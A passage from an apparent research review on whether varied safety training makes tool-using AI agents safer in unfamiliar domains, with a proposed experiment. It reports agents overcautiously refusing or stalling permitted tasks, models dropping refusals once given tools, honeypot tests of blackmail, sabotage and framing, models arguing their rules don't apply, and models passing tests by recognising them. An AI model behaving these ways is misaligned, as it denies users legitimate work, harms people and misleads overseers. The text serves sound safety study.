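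This pattern fits general caution, but the size of the loss in helpfulness suggests that the agents mostly asked questions rather than refused. Plaut lists typical scores for different kinds of behaviour. Suppose an unsafe run scores 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. A refusal scores 3 and 0, so replacing the unsafe run with a refusal loses 1.5 points of helpfulness for each point of safety gained. Pointing out what is missing and offering the user clear options scores 3 and 2, which loses only 0.5 points. The actual loss was much closer to 0.5 than to 1.5.

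Asking is often the right response to a vague request, such as the one to increase a drug dose by an unstated amount. But every ToolEmu task comes with a list of things that could go wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the trained agents would also interrupt users when there was no danger.

The test also can't rule out domain coverage, because Plaut's random split could put tasks from the same toolkit in both the training and test halves. ToolEmu averages four tasks per toolkit. If every toolkit had exactly four tasks and each task used only one toolkit, a test task would have an 88% chance of sharing its toolkit with at least one training task. Splitting the benchmark by toolkit would show whether the gains shrink on toolkits absent from training.

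The other main result concerns how long the safety gains last. Plaut measured the share that survived a later round of helpfulness training:

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

With the averages in the table, this gives

(2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) = 0.76 / 0.91 = 84%.

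However, helpfulness training on its own barely changed the average helpfulness score, which went from 2.22 to 2.21. Plaut acknowledges that this training may have been ineffective. If so, it was unlikely to undo much of the safety training.

### Matched tasks that only look alike

Researchers can measure risk discrimination directly by comparing tasks that are nearly identical except for whether the action is permitted. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 families of four such tasks in *AGENTBOUNDARY*. The tasks in a family share the same tools and general workflow but differ in how dangerous the request looks and whether the agent may carry it out.

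In one family, the agent has to add a $50,000 invoice to a budget log. The openly harmful version is a request for a falsified invoice to mislead auditors, and the openly harmless version is a request for a mock invoice in a test environment. The other two versions are harder to judge. One describes injecting a "fabricated" invoice but confines it to an isolated sandbox, while the other is worded as a routine audit but would have the agent alter the real accounts.

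The researchers tested 14 standalone models and three complete agent products. A language model scored each run, and a score of at least 2 out of 3 counted as a pass. The table shows selected results, in per cent, for the two harder versions.

| Model | Looks risky but is permitted: task completed | Looks routine but is forbidden: safe run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 |
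| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 66.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6 | 78.7 |

GPT-5.5 was almost perfectly safe on the forbidden tasks but completed fewer than a third of the permitted ones. In 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure on a matched pair was handling the forbidden task safely but not completing the permitted one. Yang and colleagues conclude that current safety mechanisms work largely like a "global caution control".

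The two versions of Qwen3.8-27B suggest a more mixed explanation. The "Uncensored" version, presumably modified to refuse less, completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks, so the ordinary version's low score probably reflects caution rather than a lack of skill. But general caution alone would have reduced unsafe runs and completed permitted tasks by about the same proportion. The ordinary version had 92% fewer unsafe runs on the forbidden tasks than the uncensored one and completed 59% fewer of the permitted tasks, so it was overcautious but could also distinguish many forbidden tasks from permitted ones.

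The benchmark probably overstates how often agents refuse legitimate work. One permitted task involves only a positive announcement about a student, but its instructions are to "penetrate" a school bulletin system and "exploit" her achievements. Few users would phrase the request that way, and it would be sensible for an agent to ask what they meant.

The exact completion rates are also uncertain. Human and automatic helpfulness scores were within one point in 91.0% of comparisons, but a one-point difference can separate a fail from a pass. When several people scored the same run, they gave identical helpfulness scores only about half the time. The gap between 28.7% and 90.2% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but smaller differences are less reliable.

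### Training an agent to tell the cases apart

Yang and colleagues also trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model to reduce both kinds of error. Before each action, this model reads the agent's stated reasoning and rewrites it if the agent is about to do harm or abandon legitimate work. The agent then chooses its action based on the revised reasoning. The table compares the trained rewriter with an untrained version and with GuardAgent, an existing defence that writes a program to check tool calls. Each cell gives the share of permitted tasks completed, followed by the share of forbidden-task runs that were safe.

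| Addition to the agent | GPT-5.5 | Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 / 99.5 | 38.5 / 83.5 |
| GuardAgent | 18.2 / 99.9 | 26.8 / 91.9 |
| Untrained rewriter | 46.7 / 87.6 | 41.9 / 83.9 |
| Trained rewriter | 57.8 / 99.5 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

GuardAgent's results look like general caution, because both agents became safer but completed fewer tasks. With the untrained rewriter, GPT-5.5 completed more tasks but became less safe. Only the trained rewriter improved on the untrained one in both safety and task completion. Across ten systems, it raised completion of permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on forbidden tasks by an average of 5.4 points.

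These gains show that training can make agents better at telling risky tasks from safe ones. It's unclear whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar domains, because the training and test families were separate but covered the same eight categories of risk. GPT-5.5's overall safety score across the four versions of the tasks also fell by 3.9 points, although its score on the disguised forbidden tasks didn't change.

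Other training methods reward both safety and useful work. ToolHazard's reward gives an idle agent nothing. When agents were trained with it, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less often and the agents completed more tasks, so caution alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several similar methods, including AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful requests with examples of multi-step tool use for harmless ones.

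### Refusals that don't carry over from chat to tools

Many models refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out when they have tools, which a generally cautious model should not do. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on the same harmful behaviours in both settings. Every model refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. With a standard agent prompt, making the tool available alone accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar pattern using 2,304 prompts, with models making the tool call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

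These results favour wider coverage over general caution as the explanation, because models often stop refusing when the format changes, even though the topic and the harm stay the same. However, the results compare formats rather than application domains. Part of the drop in refusals in the first study also came from an explicit instruction to make a tool call, so the drop partly measures how readily the models follow instructions.

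Safety training on conversations can sometimes carry over to tool use. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on written refusals that contained no tool calls, then tested them on different harmful requests. In three combinations of model and training method, the models made fewer harmful tool calls without getting worse on the harmless behaviour tested. Other combinations gave inconclusive results, and the pilot ran each only once. This unreliable transfer may help explain why Anthropic's honeypot scores improved faster when training conversations included tool definitions, even though the model never needed the tools.

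### Can principles transfer without coverage?

Anthropic's comparison of training data offers the best evidence that safe behavior can carry over to situations unlike those in training. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in the blackmail, research-sabotage and framing honeypots.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Average misbehaviour |
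|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, AI more often explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

To produce the better examples in the third row, the researchers added instructions that encouraged qualities such as honesty and respect for human decisions, then removed those instructions before training.

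The advice dataset is the least like the tests. The user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so the AI has no opportunity to misbehave. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. The AI explains the considerations but leaves the people responsible to set the limit. This dataset matched the effect of the largest honeypot dataset with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

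The honeypot-like data appears to have narrow coverage. Training on it greatly reduced misbehaviour in the three similar tests but not in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on ethical advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's released models showed the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on honeypot-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in situations very different from those scenarios far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on them.

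The way the advice dataset was made makes it harder to attribute the improvement to principles alone. In a final step, Claude rewrote the responses to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the starting 22%, so conversations about ethical dilemmas were not enough by themselves. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, but it could also have changed the tone or made the responses more deferential.

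The advice was also closer to the tests than it first appears. To generate the scenarios, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Many of the resulting dilemmas involve breaking norms or avoiding oversight to reach a reasonable goal. The training therefore covered the honeypots' central ethical problem, though with the model in a different role and without tools.

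General caution could also explain the gains. A model that always accepted the current plan and never took the initiative would pass all three honeypots, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report completion rates on harmless agent tasks alongside these results. They quote a trained model that considers five options in the blackmail scenario, including raising legitimate concerns with management, and then decides to comply with its shutdown. That seems more like judgement than reflexive refusal, but it is only one example.

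### Evidence from other attempts to teach principles

Filtering out harmful actions was even less effective in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), which trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use data. In a honeypot where the model could leak information, the leak rate rose from 4.6% to about 24% after training, whether or not the researchers had filtered the harmful actions out of the data. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training a model on the right actions without good reasoning teaches it relatively little.

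*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence that principles transfer. Models trained to reason about written principles followed new ones better than models that had only a system prompt, even in unfamiliar domains. But the trained models were given the relevant principles during the test, and the experiment didn't measure agent safety.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report a less encouraging result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons for the rules, the second said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. The reasons made little difference in tests of misalignment and honesty. On a set of agentic honeypots, the model trained on the third constitution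 did about as badly as the original model, and the other two did somewhat worse.

The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the models with constitutions gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model, but the rates were about equal by step 120. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions argued that their rules didn't apply, while the original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. For example, one model with a constitution argued that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon".

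This experiment doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result. Patriotism is a strange reason to avoid harming people, so a constitution with more relevant reasons might have worked better. Khursheed and colleagues also trained against the principles, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional training lasted through further training that rewarded harmlessness. Still, the excuses show that a model can learn to reason about its rules and use that reasoning to get around them.

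### Passing a test by recognising it

A model might also behave well in a honeypot because it recognises the scenario as a test. Its results would match those for risk discrimination in the first table, with low rates of harm in distant domains and normal performance on harmless tasks. The difference would appear only in real use, when the signs of a test were missing.

Models can often pick up these signs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly identified alignment tests and often understood their purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six open-weight models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models carry the information, but doesn't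 show whether they act on it. The term "evaluation awareness" means sensitivity to such cues and implies nothing about consciousness, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) stresses.

How often a model mentions being tested is only a rough measure of the problem. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes mentioned testing unprompted but did not often express a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so a single overall rate can mislead.

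As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its honeypots, so the models couldn't have read about them during pretraining. Even so, training on tens of millions of tokens of similar scenarios could have taught a model to recognize a honeypot. This might explain why that training worked well on the honeypots but not in the broader assessment. Test recognition is a less plausible explanation for the advice dataset's results, because the AI never faced a temptation in that dataset.

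Familiarity with the test scenarios is a bigger problem for newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran two published scenarios, on blackmail and corporate espionage, a total of 48 times across four models. It concludes that current models now refuse these scenarios unconditionally because they have been public for so long. If a developer added varied safety training to one of these models and it then got a perfect score, the score wouldn't show that the training had helped.

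Test recognition is also a concern for anti-scheming training, which tries to stop models from secretly breaking rules or deceiving their developers. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined a version that teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. According to Khursheed and colleagues, its effects weakened only slightly when the model was trained further to improve its capabilities. But a model that had only learned to recognise tests could also keep passing them after more training, so this result doesn't show whether the model had learned to avoid scheming or to recognise tests.

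## What experiment would isolate the effect of diversity?

No study described so far varied the number of environments in safety training while keeping the number of examples the same. An experiment that did so could show whether variety itself makes agents safer in held-out domains. Every agent would train on the same number of examples, drawn from one environment for some agents and from dozens for others.

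### Dividing a fixed number of scenarios

A scenario consists of one starting state, one user task and a program that checks what the agent did. Every training set contains 1,024 scenarios.

| Environments | Scenarios in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 256 |
| 16 | 64 |
| 64 | 16 |

The experiment would run as follows:

1. Sort the environments into domains, for example eight, before any training. Set one domain aside for testing.
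2. Put the environments from the other seven in a random order that takes the domains in turn. The first environment forms the smallest set, the first four form the next, and so on, so each set contains all the smaller ones.
3. Write the scenarios. In every set, half offer a chance to do harm and half are harmless, with the same mix of harms and attacks.
4. Train a copy of the same model on each set, going through the 1,024 scenarios four times. Match the total number of tokens too, because tasks take more steps in some environments than in others.
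5. Test all four agents in the domain set aside, then start again with a different domain held out.

Researchers should repeat this, adding the domains in several random orders. Chen and colleagues averaged their results over all 24 possible orders of four domains.

The sizes rise by the same factor each time so that the steps are comparable. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained agents on 50, 75 and 85 environments and reports diminishing returns in task skill because the second increase produced a smaller gain than the first, but the first increase added 25 environments and the second only ten.

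The single environment also has to be large. ToolHazard's environments have about 18 tools each, so 1,024 scenarios in one of them would probably be repetitive. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) uses apps as environments, typically with 144 tools each. Even 1,024 tasks in one app typically used only about half of its tools.

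### Why one total isn't enough

Szot and colleagues used the equal-budget design to study task skill. They divided fixed numbers of tasks among 8 to 64 generated apps and trained models to imitate a stronger model. With 64 to 512 tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model did best when they all came from eight apps. With 4,096 or more, it clearly did best with 64 apps. The researchers suggest that concentrating practice on fewer apps brings larger gains at first.

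They found a similar reversal in another team's dataset. With up to 512 tasks, training on 32 apps generally gave worse results than training on 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks it gave better results than training on 16. An experiment with 1,024 scenarios would therefore be close to the size at which the result reversed. If variety shows no benefit at that size, researchers should repeat the experiment with 4,096 scenarios before concluding that variety doesn't help.

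The study also shows why the number of starting states per task has to stay constant. The models did best with one starting database per instruction when there were few training examples, and with four when there were more than 4,096. In a later comparison of two training recipes with 32,768 tasks each, the better one had twice as many apps, but it also had four times as many starting states per task and more irrelevant data, so the improvement can't be credited to the apps alone.

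### Two control arms

An extra-data arm would test whether the narrowly trained agent just needed fresh examples. It would train an agent on 4,096 scenarios from a single environment, going through them once, which provides the same amount of practice as four passes through 1,024. If this made the agent as safe as training on 1,024 scenarios from 64 environments, developers wouldn't need the extra environments. The additional scenarios must come from the same generator, to avoid the change of task type that complicated Chen and colleagues' comparison.

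A skill-only arm would train agents in the same sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments, but with ordinary tasks in place of the risky ones and no reward for safety. It would test whether varied practice makes agents safer only because it makes them better at using tools. This is a serious possibility because Mou and colleagues found that practice without attacks made their larger model much harder to hijack in their synthetic environments.

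The part of the benefit that comes from varying the safety training is

benefit of 64 environments over 1 with safety training − the same benefit with skill-only training.

Suppose that after safety training, the unsafe-action rate is 12 points lower for agents trained in 64 environments than for agents trained in one, and that after skill-only training the same comparison gives a 5-point difference. Varied safety training then accounts for 7 of the 12 points, and better general skill could explain the other 5.

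### Rotating the held-out domain

The rotation could follow *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to learn from experience across ten rounds of a text game. The rounds share a hidden pattern, such as a secret number that always comes from the same small set. In the leave-one-out test, the researchers trained a model on three games and tested it on the fourth, holding out each game in turn. The table shows the total reward over ten rounds.

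| Test game | Untrained | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Choosing the best candidate | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Training on the other three games raised the reward on the held-out game by an average of 14%. This was 2% to 25% of the improvement from training on all four, so most of the gain depended on practice with the game itself. The study measured task skill, not safety. It also didn't test agents on a new game after training them on just one other, so it can't show whether training on three games was better than training on one.

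The safety experiment could make both comparisons because each domain is absent from training in one rotation and available in the other seven. If researchers reserve a few environments in every domain for testing, they can use the same test scenarios to compare 64-environment agents that trained in a domain with those that didn't. This would keep differences in difficulty between domains from distorting the held-out safety gap.

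### Keeping training material out of the tests

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a safety tool's score can be inflated when its training and test data are not well separated. He trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one classifier scored 0.996 on new examples from datasets it had trained on, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale.

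This was partly because 11 of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could get the answer right by recognising which dataset an example came from. Agents could take the same shortcut. If every hospital environment in training contained an attack and no shopping environment did, an agent might learn to be suspicious in hospital environments. Each environment should therefore include both risky and harmless scenarios.

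To separate training from testing, researchers should compare the names, descriptions and code of the training and test tools and remove near-copies. This would catch cases like the product-review system that appears in both of ToolHazard's lists. Researchers should also use different templates and seed data to generate the training and test scenarios, and include at least one benchmark built by another team.

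Researchers should also make a separate split of attack wording between training and testing, holding out whole families of wrappers. Any that share text, like two of ToolHazard's, should count as one family. Researchers should assign each scenario to training or testing before generating variations of it, so that a test can't be a reworded training example. They should choose which saved version of an agent to test using only its results in the training domains.

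### Pairing risky tests with harmless ones

Each risky test scenario needs a harmless match with the same tools and nearly the same request. For example, the user might want to delete a folder of temporary files in both versions, but in the risky one the folder also contains the only copy of the company's accounts. An agent passes the pair only if it completes the harmless task and avoids harm in the risky version.

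This score reveals general caution. The invented agent described earlier halts at random in half of its runs, which cuts its unsafe actions from 40% to 20% and its completed harmless tasks from 80% to 40%. If the two results in each pair are independent, the share of pairs it passes falls from 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% to 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%.

### Why domains are the unit of evidence

A thousand tests in an online bank give a precise estimate for that bank, but say little about how an agent would behave in a hospital. To estimate the average benefit in unfamiliar domains, researchers should calculate the benefit separately in each held-out domain and treat each result as one observation. The 95% interval around the average is then

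± t × s / √n,

where n is the number of domains, s is the standard deviation of the benefit between them, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer domains. If s is 10 points, this gives

8 domains: 2.365 × 10 / √8 = 8.4 points

20 domains: 2.093 × 10 / √20 = 4.7 points.

With only four domains, as in AgentDojo, the interval would be ±15.9 points.

Adding test cases improves precision much less than adding domains. Suppose each agent acts unsafely about 30% of the time and faces 1,000 cases in each of eight domains. Treating all 8,000 cases as independent would give an interval of about ±1.4 points, which is far too narrow for a claim about new domains. Accounting for differences between domains as well as random test error widens the interval to ±8.5 points. Twenty domains with 100 cases each would narrow it to ±5.6 points, with a quarter as many cases in total.

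In LatentGym, the gains in the four held-out games were 20%, 21%, 12% and 2%. The average is 14%, with an interval of about ±14 points, so the lower end is close to zero. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the agents in different rotations share much of their training data.

### What each answer would look like

The table uses invented figures. Each cell gives the results for agents trained on 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments, in that order.

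| Answer | Unsafe actions in held-out domains (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | 40 / 32 / 25 / 20 | 80 / 80 / 80 / 80 |
| Saturation | 40 / 28 / 22 / 22 | 80 / 80 / 80 / 80 |
| General caution | 40 / 32 / 25 / 20 | 80 / 64 / 50 / 40 |
| Coverage alone | 40 / 40 / 40 / 40 | 80 / 80 / 80 / 80 |

A real benefit would also have to be larger than the improvement in the skill-only arm. Safety training might instead make all four agents equally cautious in general, however varied it is. They would then all be safer than the untrained model and complete fewer harmless tasks, but variety would have no effect.

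If coverage alone explains the gains, an agent should become much safer in a domain once its training includes that domain. *EnvScaler* (2026) trained one agent on the half of its environments most similar to the test set and another on the least similar half, and found only minor differences in task skill. If the same comparison showed a large difference in safety, that would point to coverage.

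Saturation is the hardest answer to establish. With eight domains, the experiment could find no difference between 16 and 64 environments and still not rule out a benefit of 8 points. Narrowing the interval to ±4 points would take about 27 domains if the effect varied as much as in the calculation above. Even then, four sizes would be too few to estimate the floor in the diminishing-returns formula.

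### Cost, and a version for a small laboratory

Generating the scenarios would be fairly cheap. One nested series needs 3,328 scenarios, and the extra-data arm needs another 3,072. At ToolHazard's prices of about 3 cents per scenario and 5 cents per attack, the total would be at most about $510, or about $4,100 for eight rotations that share no scenarios. The real cost would be higher because unusable tasks would have to be replaced, and Mou and colleagues had to discard over 40% of their attacked tasks.

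Training would take far more compute. The main and skill-only arms need 32 agents each and the extra-data arm needs eight, for a total of 72 even with a single random order. Training them by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per scenario, would take about 2.4 million runs. Szot and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took too much compute to repeat for every setting, so they collected successful runs from a stronger model once and trained 849 models on different subsets of those runs. Testing those models on two benchmarks still took 1.8 million runs.

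A small laboratory could also use imitation as a shortcut, though this may understate the value of variety. In Chen and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning raised the average score by 4.6 points with one training domain and by 5.6 points with four.

The laboratory could also start from published environments. *EnvSched* (2026) lists sets of 85, 191 and 1,000 environments. The set of 191, from *EnvScaler*, has about 7,000 scenarios, or about 37 per environment. That is enough for the widest training set, which needs 16 per environment, but the narrower training sets would need new scenarios. The laboratory would also have to add attacks or other hazards, since all three published sets were built to teach task skill. ToolHazard's 88 environments already contain attacks, but so many of these environments concern health that the laboratory would need to add some from other domains.

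A smaller experiment could compare 4 and 64 environments, with safety and skill-only training and eight held-out domains. This would take 32 imitation runs on a small model. Under the assumptions above, it could detect a benefit of 10 points but could easily miss one of 3 or 4. With only two sizes, it also couldn't show where the benefit levels off.
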